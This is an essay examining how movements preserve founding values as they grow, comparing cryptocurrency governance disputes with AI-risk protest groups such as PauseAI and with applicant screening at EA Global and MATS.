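Investors also seem to come and go with the price. In December 2017, when bitcoin reached a record high, about 58% of owners cited investment as their main reason for owning it, according to IT Business' *Canadians using Bitcoin for investment purposes, Bank of Canada says*. The share was 39% in 2019, after a crash, and 60% in 2021, during another boom. If many speculators leave when prices fall, as Iannaccone's theory would predict, the damage they do may be partly temporary.

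These answers are a poor measure of founding values, though. *The Christian Science Monitor* interviewed Gabriel Álvarez, an Argentine software developer who queued at three banks to withdraw his savings and put them into cryptocurrency because he didn't trust the peso. A survey would probably count him as an investor, but his reason was close to Nakamoto's. Someone who pays with bitcoin to get a discount would count as a payment user without caring about the founding values. The surveys also began seven years after Bitcoin did, so nobody knows what the earliest owners would have answered.

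How people store their coins may be more revealing. An exchange is a company that trades cryptocurrency and usually stores coins for its customers. Anyone who leaves coins there is trusting a middleman, and customers of the exchange FTX could not withdraw theirs when it collapsed. Analysts who trace exchanges' accounts have usually estimated that exchanges hold less than a fifth of all bitcoins. This figure doesn't show how many owners avoid middlemen, as the founders wanted, because it measures coins rather than people. If ten people keep a total of 90 coins themselves and 90 people leave a total of ten coins with an exchange, the exchange has only 10% of the coins but 90% of the owners.

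### Who holds the votes

Many projects let the owners of a token vote on rules and spending, usually with one vote per token. Such a project is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Owners who don't want to vote can lend their votes to a delegate.

In practice, a few people have most of the power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 54 of these projects and found that in the median one, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten about 98%. In about two-thirds of the projects with a known quorum, the largest delegate could meet it alone. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) found that voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal hold 76.2% of the voting power. Exchanges could vote with the many tokens they hold, but so far they haven't.

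Unequal wealth only partly explains why power is concentrated. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) found that the rules for registering tokens, locking them up and delegating votes concentrate power further, although designers introduced them to improve security or participation.

We can't tell from this whether the powerful voters share the founders' values. Suppose 1,000 founding members own ten million tokens, and 100,000 newcomers then buy one million between them. The newcomers are 99% of the members but have only 9% of the votes. Token voting can therefore protect a project from a crowd of small buyers, but not from one rich buyer or from founders who sell their tokens.

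### Two disputes over the rules

Bitcoin's users add payments to the list in batches called blocks, about every ten minutes. For years the software limited each block to one megabyte, enough for only a few payments a second worldwide. In *Interview with Ray Dillinger* (2018), Dillinger, an early reader of Nakamoto's proposal, recalls thinking at the time that a system that sent every payment to every user could never grow beyond small communities.

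By 2015 Bitcoin's blocks were filling up, and a group of developers and companies wanted to raise the limit on their size so that payments would stay cheap as more people joined. Opponents replied that bigger blocks would make it expensive to run a computer that checks every payment, so ordinary users would have to trust the companies that could afford one. Both sides were defending a founding value. In May 2017 more than 50 companies, backed by most of the computing power that produces the blocks, agreed to double the limit. In August some supporters of bigger blocks left to start their own currency, Bitcoin Cash, which has always been worth far less than bitcoin. Many users refused to install the software for the doubling, and the organisers gave up in November, though Bitcoin did adopt a smaller change that fits more payments into each block.

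So the well-funded companies lost, which is some evidence that a movement can resist its richest newcomers. However, many investors may have liked the result because they wanted a scarce asset and didn't mind slow payments. Many of the people who cared most about everyday payments also left in the split, so Bitcoin's remaining users later agreed more partly because those who disagreed had gone.

Ethereum, a newer blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, went through its own dispute in 2016. An investment fund called The DAO, whose rules were a program on Ethereum, had raised about $150 million. In June someone used a flaw in the program to take roughly a third of it. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description of it in words, and the code had allowed the withdrawal. Purists argued that a system built to need no trusted authority couldn't let people reverse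 a transaction just because they disliked the outcome. But Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, supported a reversal, and about a month later most of the network installed software that returned the money. The objectors kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

Newcomers aren't solely to blame for this. Ethereum's own leaders set aside the principle, although The DAO's investors had an obvious reason to support them. People also disagree about whether the reversal was a betrayal, since someone who valued Ethereum as a way to protect people's property could see it as consistent with that aim.

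Newcomers can't easily change rules written into software, because buying a coin doesn't alter the software and people who do nothing keep the old rules. This favours the founders' choices but doesn't guarantee them. Ethereum's rules changed within weeks once most of the people running the software wanted them to. Customs are even less secure, because people can stop caring about privacy or start leaving coins on an exchange without installing anything.

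Investors' financial interest also protects some rules better than others. Every bitcoin owner would lose if someone created more than 21 million bitcoins, so investors have good reason to defend that limit. They have no similar stake in privacy, which can even lower the price if it brings trouble with regulators.

The same inertia hinders people who think Bitcoin has already strayed. In January 2026 some of them wanted a new rule to limit the non-payment data that people store in its blocks. ForkLog reported that 729 of 24,482 computers on the network, about 3%, had signalled support.

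### The case for letting everyone in

Perhaps the founders should have wanted investors. Hughes wrote that "we can't get privacy unless we all do", and he thought privacy would spread only if people adopted the tools together. If only ten people use a private payment system, an investigator who sees a payment has ten suspects. If a million people use it, each of them is much safer, including the dissident who needs it most. The newcomers help even if they have never heard of the cypherpunks.

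Investors also paid for the technology. Y Combinator's interview *CoinList Cofounder Andy Bromberg and Ramon Recuero* argues that token sales let small teams develop the basic systems on which networks run, which previously only governments, universities and very large companies could afford to do. CoinList helps projects sell tokens, so Bromberg has an interest in this view, but it could still be right. Ito's complaint suggests comparing the useful work that the money paid for with the useful work that developers abandoned to chase it, but nobody seems to have done this.

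Adoption doesn't always serve the founding values. The UN World Food Programme saved $3.5 million in fees by using a private version of Ethereum to send aid to more than a million refugees. This was a good use of the technology, but users of a private blockchain must still trust its operator. Most investors who leave their coins with an exchange also don't make a dissident's transactions any harder to pick out.

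### Ethereum's return to its founding values

The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, has recently tried to restore the founding values. In October 2025, according to its announcements page, *Organizational* (2026), its staff appointed new leaders for its privacy work and conceded that blockchains often lacked privacy protections. The following February, Bankless reported, Buterin said that Ethereum "should not compromise on core properties", by which he meant open-source code, privacy, security and resistance to censorship.

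In March 2026 the foundation's board published a 38-page "Mandate" that made these four properties non-negotiable. In it the Ethereum Foundation (2026) states that "a billion users in a centralized silo is not a success". The board thinks standards are much easier to lose than to regain, so it wants to start with very high ones. It also wants the foundation to become less necessary over time, until Ethereum can carry on without it.

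Staff had objected to the Mandate since seeing a draft in February. The draft included a mock software licence in which developers pledge to take their own lives if they stop sharing their code. According to *The Ethereum Foundation is officially a corporate suicide cult* (Gerard, 2026), a hostile account, nearly 80 of about 250 employees wanted the passage removed, but the board kept it in the published version as part of an illustration. When managers then asked staff to commit to the Mandate personally, the foundation's co-executive director, Bastian Aue, told them the passage was not meant literally.

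Much of what is known about the dispute comes from a lawsuit that a former employee, Kayleen Fulton, filed in November 2026. According to *Ethereum Foundation Allegedly Fired Cancer Patient Who Objected to Suicide Pledge* (Torpey, 2026), Fulton alleges that Aue gave staff a few days to commit or be treated as having resigned. Fifty-three employees signed a letter that supported the Mandate's general direction but refused to affirm it on those terms. Aue let them keep their jobs, but Fulton alleges that he fired her and the letter's other organiser less than two weeks later. She alleges that her dismissal was retaliation and disability discrimination. Lawyers for an affiliate of the foundation have denied any wrongdoing.

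Whatever the court decides, asking for a signature was a bad way to find out who held the founding values. An opportunist would have signed at once. Many who refused agreed with most of the document but took promises too seriously to make one they didn't mean. The Mandate's own rule for choosing which outside teams to support is a better test: ignore what people say and look at the choices they have made.

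The foundation has also lost many staff. Unchained counted at least eight senior departures in 2026, and in June the foundation cut 54 jobs, about a fifth of its staff, in a reorganisation meant partly to carry out the Mandate. Protos' *Bizarre Ethereum Foundation anime letter blamed for mass resignations* notes that no departing contributor had named the Mandate as the reason. In July the board gained a member who had written a cypherpunk manifesto for Ethereum. The foundation's leaders may now be closer to the founding values than they were in 2024, but they control only what the foundation does, and the board itself says that most people still use Ethereum through partly centralised services.

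### What carries over to other movements

Members of PauseAI don't get richer when someone else joins. A movement without a tradable asset should therefore attract fewer opportunists than cryptocurrency did, and its members have less reason to ignore the opportunists who do join. The closest equivalent in the AI risk movement is that some donors and company staff hold stakes in AI companies, but the value of those stakes depends on the companies' success, not on how many people join the movement.

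Splitting is also harder for a campaign than for a cryptocurrency. When Bitcoin Cash broke away, everyone who owned bitcoin received the same number of new coins and kept the old ones. A campaign that splits has to divide its staff and donors, and the public may still blame each half for what the other does.

Campaigners can make their central demand hard to change, as cryptocurrency software is, but they would need people to enforce it, and those people can change their minds. A fixed demand would also be riskier for campaigners than a fixed supply of coins is for Bitcoin, because what makes AI dangerous may look different in two years.

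The argument for welcoming a crowd applies only partly to movements concerned with AI risk. Someone who uses private payments for convenience protects dissidents without having to agree with anyone. A new supporter of a pause in AI development can likewise add to the pressure on politicians whatever her reasons, but those reasons start to matter if she also speaks to journalists, organises protests or helps choose the group's next demand.

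## AI protest groups and broad coalitions

For years, most people in the AI risk movement did not want a mass movement. They wrote long blog posts and briefed officials in private, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many of them changed their minds in 2025 and 2026. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, wrote a book for general readers with his colleague Nate Soares, and the two met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Most of the people the movement now hoped to reach had never heard of LessWrong, and many were more worried about their jobs than about extinction.

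### The size of the protest groups

A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. In February 2026, about 300 marched through London in a protest that PauseAI organised with groups concerned about the harms AI already causes. Da Rui and Fournes, writing on PauseAI's behalf in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe it as the largest AI safety protest up to then.

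That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said the days that followed were the kind of chance campaigners had dreamed of, and urged people in AI safety to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians.

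The crowds grew in some places that autumn but not in others. The later figures in the table come from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (Techkoll, 2026). *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) gives the same figure for November as Mills.

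| Date | Protest | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and partners, London | About 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and 200 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | PauseAI Sweden, Stockholm | Several hundred |
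| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

PauseAI's London crowd more than tripled in nine months but was still small. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once explained the small turnouts by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* If she is right, protests can only become large by attracting people outside that group.

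Membership is harder to count because each group counts something different. PauseAI has more than 15 national groups and gets about 200 volunteer applications a month, more than its staff can handle. Its French chapter has over 100 paying members. PauseAI US, a separate organization, reports holding 194 meetings with lawmakers and founding more than 50 local groups in 25 states, though some of those groups may no longer be active.

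PauseAI has had too little money to attract many opportunists who want a salary, although a movement in the news can still attract those who want influence. By mid-2026, its staff and volunteers had spent less than $600,000 in three years and expected to run out of money in October, though a later donation extended their funding by about two months. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone, and ControlAI's budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's, according to Fournes. Leading the Future, an opposing network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026.

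### Coalitions across the parties

A broad coalition admits people with different motives as long as they back a common demand. Humans First, an American advocacy group, tries to build one from the left and the right. Alex McCoy, a former Marine who helped organise events for Kamala Harris, leads its work with the left, and Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, leads its work with conservatives, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Spitfire News reported that the group's organisers toured Florida, visiting four cities in the first week, and promoted the tour on Steve Bannon's programme.

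Kremer also helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, though she did not storm the Capitol. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts that Spaziani, who was campaigning against a local data centre, learned of Kremer's role in the rally only on the day of her own event, when journalists asked about the national group co-hosting it. Spaziani tried to bring the conversation back to the data centre. Kremer brought experience and contacts that a local group lacks, but Spaziani had to face questions about Kremer's past.

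The Future of Life Institute's campaigns have become broader too. Its October 2025 statement contained a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. Five months later, the Pro-Human AI Declaration had 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A union official might sign such a list for its principles on work and a pastor for its principles on family, so their signatures are weak evidence that they support the ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

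On 20 October 2026 a group called Irreplaceable held a national walkout in the United States to "freeze AI". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations. At least three of them (Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race) campaign mainly on AI risk. Most of the others are progressive groups with older causes, such as the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and a nurses' union. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze on the rapid development of AI and wanted Congress to regulate it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organisers' web page also quoted a warning that AI could kill all humans. A coalition drawn so heavily from one side of politics could make a freeze look like a left-wing cause. Organisers at PauseAI US particularly want to avoid this because they have watched it happen to climate change.

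### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to mobilise many people, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies, which come with simpler demands. He expects that when the leaders can't explain what to do next about extinction, members with clear demands, such as stopping a data centre, will gradually take over the movement.

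Leicht thinks message discipline would not prevent this, because the right policy on AI keeps changing. Campaigners who had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be demanding something nobody could carry out. A few experts can switch to a better policy in a week, but thousands of people who have marched for the old one may see the switch as a betrayal.

It is also hard to tell whether a campaign against extinction is working. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone agreed that fewer deaths meant success. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories may make things worse. Leicht gives the example of a company that stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally.

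Leicht also expected opponents to claim that donors had manufactured the public's anger. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. In his view, if wealthy AI safety donors had organised it, senators could have ignored it, along with the complaints of people nobody had organised. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, did call Humans First a fake grassroots movement built by effective altruists. The article supports Leicht's prediction, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true or that it persuaded any politician.

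Leicht accepts working with people who care about other things, but recommends separate groups for separate constituencies, such as workers, artists or young people. He praises Encode, a youth group that made progress by supporting a law on child sexual abuse material. He objects to uniting these people in one movement that AI safety donors build and whose mistakes the public will blame on every AI safety organisation.

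### The organisers' reply

McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI whatever the AI safety community does, and that the groups that turn up will shape the law. He thinks people are now feeling AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He attributes these problems to a small set of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. But this explanation covers only part of what worries the founders of the AI risk movement, because even a government laboratory with excellent oversight could lose control of an AI system if nobody knew how to control it.

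John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, cares most about extinction but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to seek out parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres. His own experience is slight evidence against this plan, since he got involved because of a magazine article in which Yudkowsky said that everyone on Earth would die.

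Polling supports Sherman's approach, though. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. People may still worry a good deal about existential risk, but a campaign that mentions nothing else leaves out every concern they rank higher. Politicians also seem to want evidence of wider support. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public backing, according to da Rui and Fournes. This is only one politician's remark, and da Rui and Fournes reported it while raising money to build that backing.

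McCoy doubts that talk of extinction will bring hundreds of people to a protest. PauseAI's November rally in London is some evidence against this, since about 1,000 people came to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, which also wanted to halt the expansion of data centres, drew only hundreds. But nobody surveyed the crowds, so many of PauseAI's marchers may have come because they were worried about their jobs.

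Both sides can cite the Senate vote in their favor. Steve Bannon's followers helped to win it for their own reasons for distrusting technology companies, so an alliance of people with different motives had power. But AI safety groups had not built that alliance, and Leicht says PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon.

### Agreeing on the demand and not the reasons

Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all kinds of concerns about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Its supporters include illustrators worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. Support for a pause is a practical test of membership because people can show it by asking a politician for one, whereas their motives can't be checked. The test also suits this demand because a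 pause would help both illustrators and people who fear extinction.

PauseAI's international organisation asks for more. Its federation charter, which PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, commits local groups to a common mission, values and message. The mission is a pause until binding safety standards exist, and the charter specifies that PauseAI is not against technology and does not want a permanent halt. Chapters adopt a code of conduct, and every member signs one. If a chapter strays, the central staff can withdraw its right to use the name. PauseAI also refuses to associate with general anti-AI feeling, which would rule out some allies that Humans First might accept.

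None of these rules requires members to care most about catastrophe, and many don't. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of new members are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. If most earlier members put extinction first, recruiting this mix of people would lower the share of members who do, which would worry Leicht, but raise their number, which Sherman would welcome.

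Newcomers might come to share the founders' concern through socialisation. Da Rui and Fournes report that after the February march in London, people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". But a marcher who works on AI safety recalled that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march, and that people at the discussion tables only listed their worries and nobody seemed to change their mind. The marcher also complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction that day. If so, a newcomer open to persuasion would have had little chance to hear why the founders wanted a pause.

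PauseAI's Australian director says volunteers there always bring conversations with politicians back to extinction. The group's recent campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", was also meant to lead people from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction. Organisers could find out whether the campaign works by asking recruits what worries them most when they join and again six months later.

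Members' reasons for joining a coalition start to matter when a government addresses only some of their concerns. Suppose 1,000 people support a freeze on AI: 300 because of jobs, 300 because of data centres, 200 because of children and 200 because of extinction. If the government restricted data centres near homes and passed a child-safety law, 500 of them might stop campaigning, even though companies could continue to build more powerful AI elsewhere. A coalition that had asked members only whether they supported the freeze would not have known how easily it could lose half of them.

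AI companies could also exploit a vague demand. One critic of PauseAI's plan imagined them setting up a sham body to regulate themselves, then using it to block everyone else's research and exempt their own. Fournes replied that a precise demand makes a movement much harder to capture. But he also calls the pause an instrument, and he and da Rui say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. He would find it harder to lead members to that alternative the more firmly they were attached to the pause.

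### Threats and violence

Nearly all AI protest groups reject violence, but they differ on which tactics they allow. PauseAI's organisers forbid all illegal activity. Stop AI's organisers accept peaceful law-breaking, though they count property damage as violence.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat, which reportedly came from someone described as one of Stop AI's senior activists. Both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. Stop AI's leaders also argued that year about whether to remain non-violent. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence and allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall, during the argument. Kirchner disappeared afterwards and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI's organisers said they had removed both of the group's co-founders in 2025.

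Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Police also arrested two people over a separate shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

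Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist, but according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had no role in the group and never attended an event. The statement says he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. After the attack the moderators banned him, and one began deleting his messages, as they normally do after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI's leaders had an interest in playing down the connection, but their account is specific enough for investigators to check.

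People who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many people on social media cheered it. Jokes on Reddit are poor evidence of what anyone would do, but they suggest that organisers recruiting from the wider public can't assume a commitment to non-violence.

Violent language can come from inside the movement too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reported that clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The Center could act quickly because he was an employee and his words were on record.

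Militants don't always harm the moderates who share their cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, but her organisation's researchers credit them with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. She distinguishes such disruption from violence, which can discredit a whole movement. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, and he doubts that people could do so if the same donors funded both.

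### What rules can do about members and strangers

Organisers can train members, take away their roles, expel them, or stop a chapter from using the name, but they can't control what people do after being expelled. Elmore had already expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI US. Expelling people protected each group's code of conduct, but it can also leave people with fewer moderate companions to restrain them, as in Yudkowsky's theory of evaporative cooling.

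PauseAI asks protesters to pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, but someone who only posts in an open forum never makes that pledge and has no position to lose. Moderators can delete messages, issue warnings and ban people, but they can't reliably identify who is dangerous. Suppose one user in 100,000 would commit a violent attack, and moderators have a method that detects 90% of such people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a server with 100,000 users, they would flag about 1,000 harmless people and probably the one dangerous person. Banning all of them would be unfair and wouldn't stop an attacker who could plan alone. Reporting specific threats to the police is more useful.

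Growth makes an incident more likely even if newcomers are exactly as peaceful as the founders. If each person independently has a one in 100,000 chance of committing an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

for a movement of *n* people. That is about 1% for 1,000 people and 63% for 100,000. This doesn't mean that the movement causes the attacks, because some of these people would have been just as dangerous outside it. PauseAI's leaders argue that isolated, frightened people are more dangerous than people in a community that urges restraint and gives them something peaceful to do. Transformer similarly observes that the climate movement grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Even if organising does reduce violence overall, a larger movement will have more attackers whom journalists can connect to it.

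### Keeping a demand, a motive and a code of conduct

So far PauseAI has been better at keeping its demand than at keeping its founders' main motive. Its members still want what they wanted in 2023, although Fournes has replaced Joep Meindertsma as leader and a small professional team now makes the decisions that about 20 volunteers used to make. Outsiders can check this by comparing old and new documents, which also show where a campaign has widened, as the Future of Life Institute's did between October 2025 and March 2026. But the best available figure on members' motives is one Australian volunteer's guess.

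The meaning of a code of conduct can change while its wording stays the same. Later in 2026 PauseAI's leaders publicly withdrew their endorsement of PauseAI US, largely because of Elmore's personal attacks on people who work for or cooperate with AI companies. They argued that attacking people's character was incompatible with non-violence. Critics replied that harsh judgement is not violence, and that a movement has to be able to say when powerful people are untrustworthy. Because PauseAI US was a separate organisation, PauseAI's leaders could only disown it, not discipline it as they could a chapter. The two groups had almost the same name, so the leaders had to rely on the public to tell them apart.

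## How movements screen and train members

Anyone can join a protest, but staff choose who gets a conference place, a fellowship or a grant. PauseAI's organisers ask members to support a demand and sign a code of conduct, but do not ask about their motives. Organisations in effective altruism and AI safety research usually try to learn more about applicants, and they still accept some people they should reject and reject some they should accept.

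Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are insincere. Its screening process rejects 70 of the 100, but also 135 (15%) of the 900 sincere applicants. The programme admits 795 people, including 30 insincere ones, so the insincere share falls from 10% to 3.8%. But about two-thirds of the 205 people it rejects are sincere.

In general, if a share *b* of applicants are insincere, and the screen catches a fraction *d* of them and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of the rest, the insincere share of those admitted is

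*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When fewer applicants are insincere, a larger share of the rejections are mistakes. If only 20 of the 1,000 were insincere, the same screen would reject 14 of them and 147 sincere people, so 91% of those rejected would be sincere. Staff are unlikely to notice these mistakes, because they may eventually catch an insincere applicant they let in but seldom hear again from the people they turned away.

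### Who gets into EA Global

EA Global is effective altruism's main series of conferences. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), its staff mainly consider whether applicants understand the movement's core ideas and are in a position to act on them. One person reads each application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. Reviewers may search for the applicant online or contact a reference. Since 2024, CEA has asked for less knowledge of effective altruism from applicants with long experience elsewhere, such as 15 years of running nonprofits.

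Applicants can disagree with the movement's usual views if they explain why. Someone who admits that most effective altruists wouldn't prioritise their cause, and argues that this is a mistake, does better than someone who calls the same cause "obviously in line with EA principles". This is a sensible way to tell disagreement from ignorance, but it means dissenters have to write a more careful application than people who agree.

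| Year | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% |
| 2021 (includes people invited to attend online) | 1,768 | 92% |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% |

Newcomers are less likely to get in than the overall rate suggests. The Uni Groups Team (2025) reported in *Uni Groups Team's quick takes* that about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants got in during 2024, but only about half of those applying for the first time got into the 2025 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area.

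Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that the conference should admit anyone who wants to attend. He doubted that anyone could identify promising people, citing his own early twenties, when he was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year. He also thought that choosing people who fit the current idea of promise would keep out those with new ideas. For example, the conversation he remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against making drink the default at social events. Some conscientious people, including Alexander, had stopped applying for fear of taking a place from someone keener, although CEA's staff said they admitted everyone who met the standard. He suggested opening the conference and keeping only the networking app selective.

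CEA's staff replied that many useful conversations start by chance at lunch or between talks, so a selective app wouldn't protect them. When they published the 84% approval rate, Alexander asked why they didn't admit nearly everyone, since they believed the bar discouraged good applicants. They answered that without a bar, many more unsuitable people would apply. The approval rate can't settle this disagreement, which is about people who have never applied.

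CEA could learn more by admitting a random half of its borderline applicants, then asking both those admitted and those rejected a year later what they were working on and what they cared about. Comparing the two groups would show whether attending changes people, and whether staff had been right to hesitate. At the 2024 cost of about $1,600 per attendee, admitting 100 extra people would cost about $160,000.

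EA Global's admissions bar also deliberately keeps out many sincere people. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* describes people who work in ordinary jobs and donate as historically the "lifeblood of EA", but says that EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. A donor who has given away a tenth of their income for ten years might therefore be rejected, while an ambitious graduate with a good plan and weaker convictions gets in. Regional EAGx conferences have broader standards and serve about twice as many people. CEA's staff stress that a rejection is not a judgement of someone's commitment, but rejected applicants may still take it as one. After three refusals, one applicant published their correspondence with CEA in *My personal story of rejection from EA Global*.

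### Choosing people to train

Introductory courses let people screen themselves. Effective altruist groups and BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, assign readings for small groups of students to discuss, and students who lose interest can drop out. Others finish and discover that they disagree, like the safety fellow Ben West described. Finishing a course is therefore weak evidence of shared values. The courses also teach students what to write on their next application, and CEA's staff count them as a way to gain the knowledge they look for.

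MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, is much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. An AI model removed those who clearly fell short, further scoring reduced the rest to about 600, and mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. About 120 received offers.

The application tested applicants' values, or at least their opinions. Applicants ranked various risks from AI, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of the applications, reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference order, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. If you picked at random one applicant whom mentors had ranked and one whom they hadn't, the ranked applicant would have the higher score about 65% of the time.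 For the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in, the equivalent figure was about 53%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

This shows that people who agree with MATS about AI risk are more likely to get in, but not that they care more about the risk or will still care in five years. The result could also be partly circular if the same answers were used in earlier stages of selection.

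References from inside the field were associated with a larger difference. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Such a referee may have watched the applicant work for months, which is better evidence than an essay. But only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had one, and equally committed people who live far from the field's offices may never have met anyone who could write them a reference.

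MATS (2026) also compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the people they admitted. Across three intakes, a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Part of the reason may be that few applicants with low scores got in, which could make the test look less predictive than it is. Everything in the applications together explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the first intake, 34% in the second and 26% in the third. The ratings mostly reflect a single overall impression, and they measure how well people did the research, not why they did it.

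In a recruitment notice, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This is encouraging, but one would expect it whether MATS had chosen committed people or had chosen ambitious people and prepared them for a growing field with well-paid jobs. When MATS asked alumni in a voluntary survey how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. Sincere researchers need a CV too, so the answer doesn't identify opportunists, but it does show that MATS offers something opportunists would want.

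### Tests that people can learn to pass

Applicants can easily learn how they are expected to rank AI risks, because the movement's essays are free to read, and they can pick up phrases like "scope sensitivity" in an afternoon. CEA's staff keep some of their criteria vague because they worry that people will tailor their answers. Applicants can also get an AI model to write their answers. MATS forbids this unless a form allows it, and the analysis *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* describes how the programme ran applicants' answers through software that looks for AI-written text. The software may catch applicants who used AI, but it won't catch those who wrote insincere answers themselves.

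If opportunists learn to pass the screen in the example, so that it catches only 20 of the 100, they make up 9.5% of those admitted. The screen then barely reduces their share, but it still rejects 135 sincere people.

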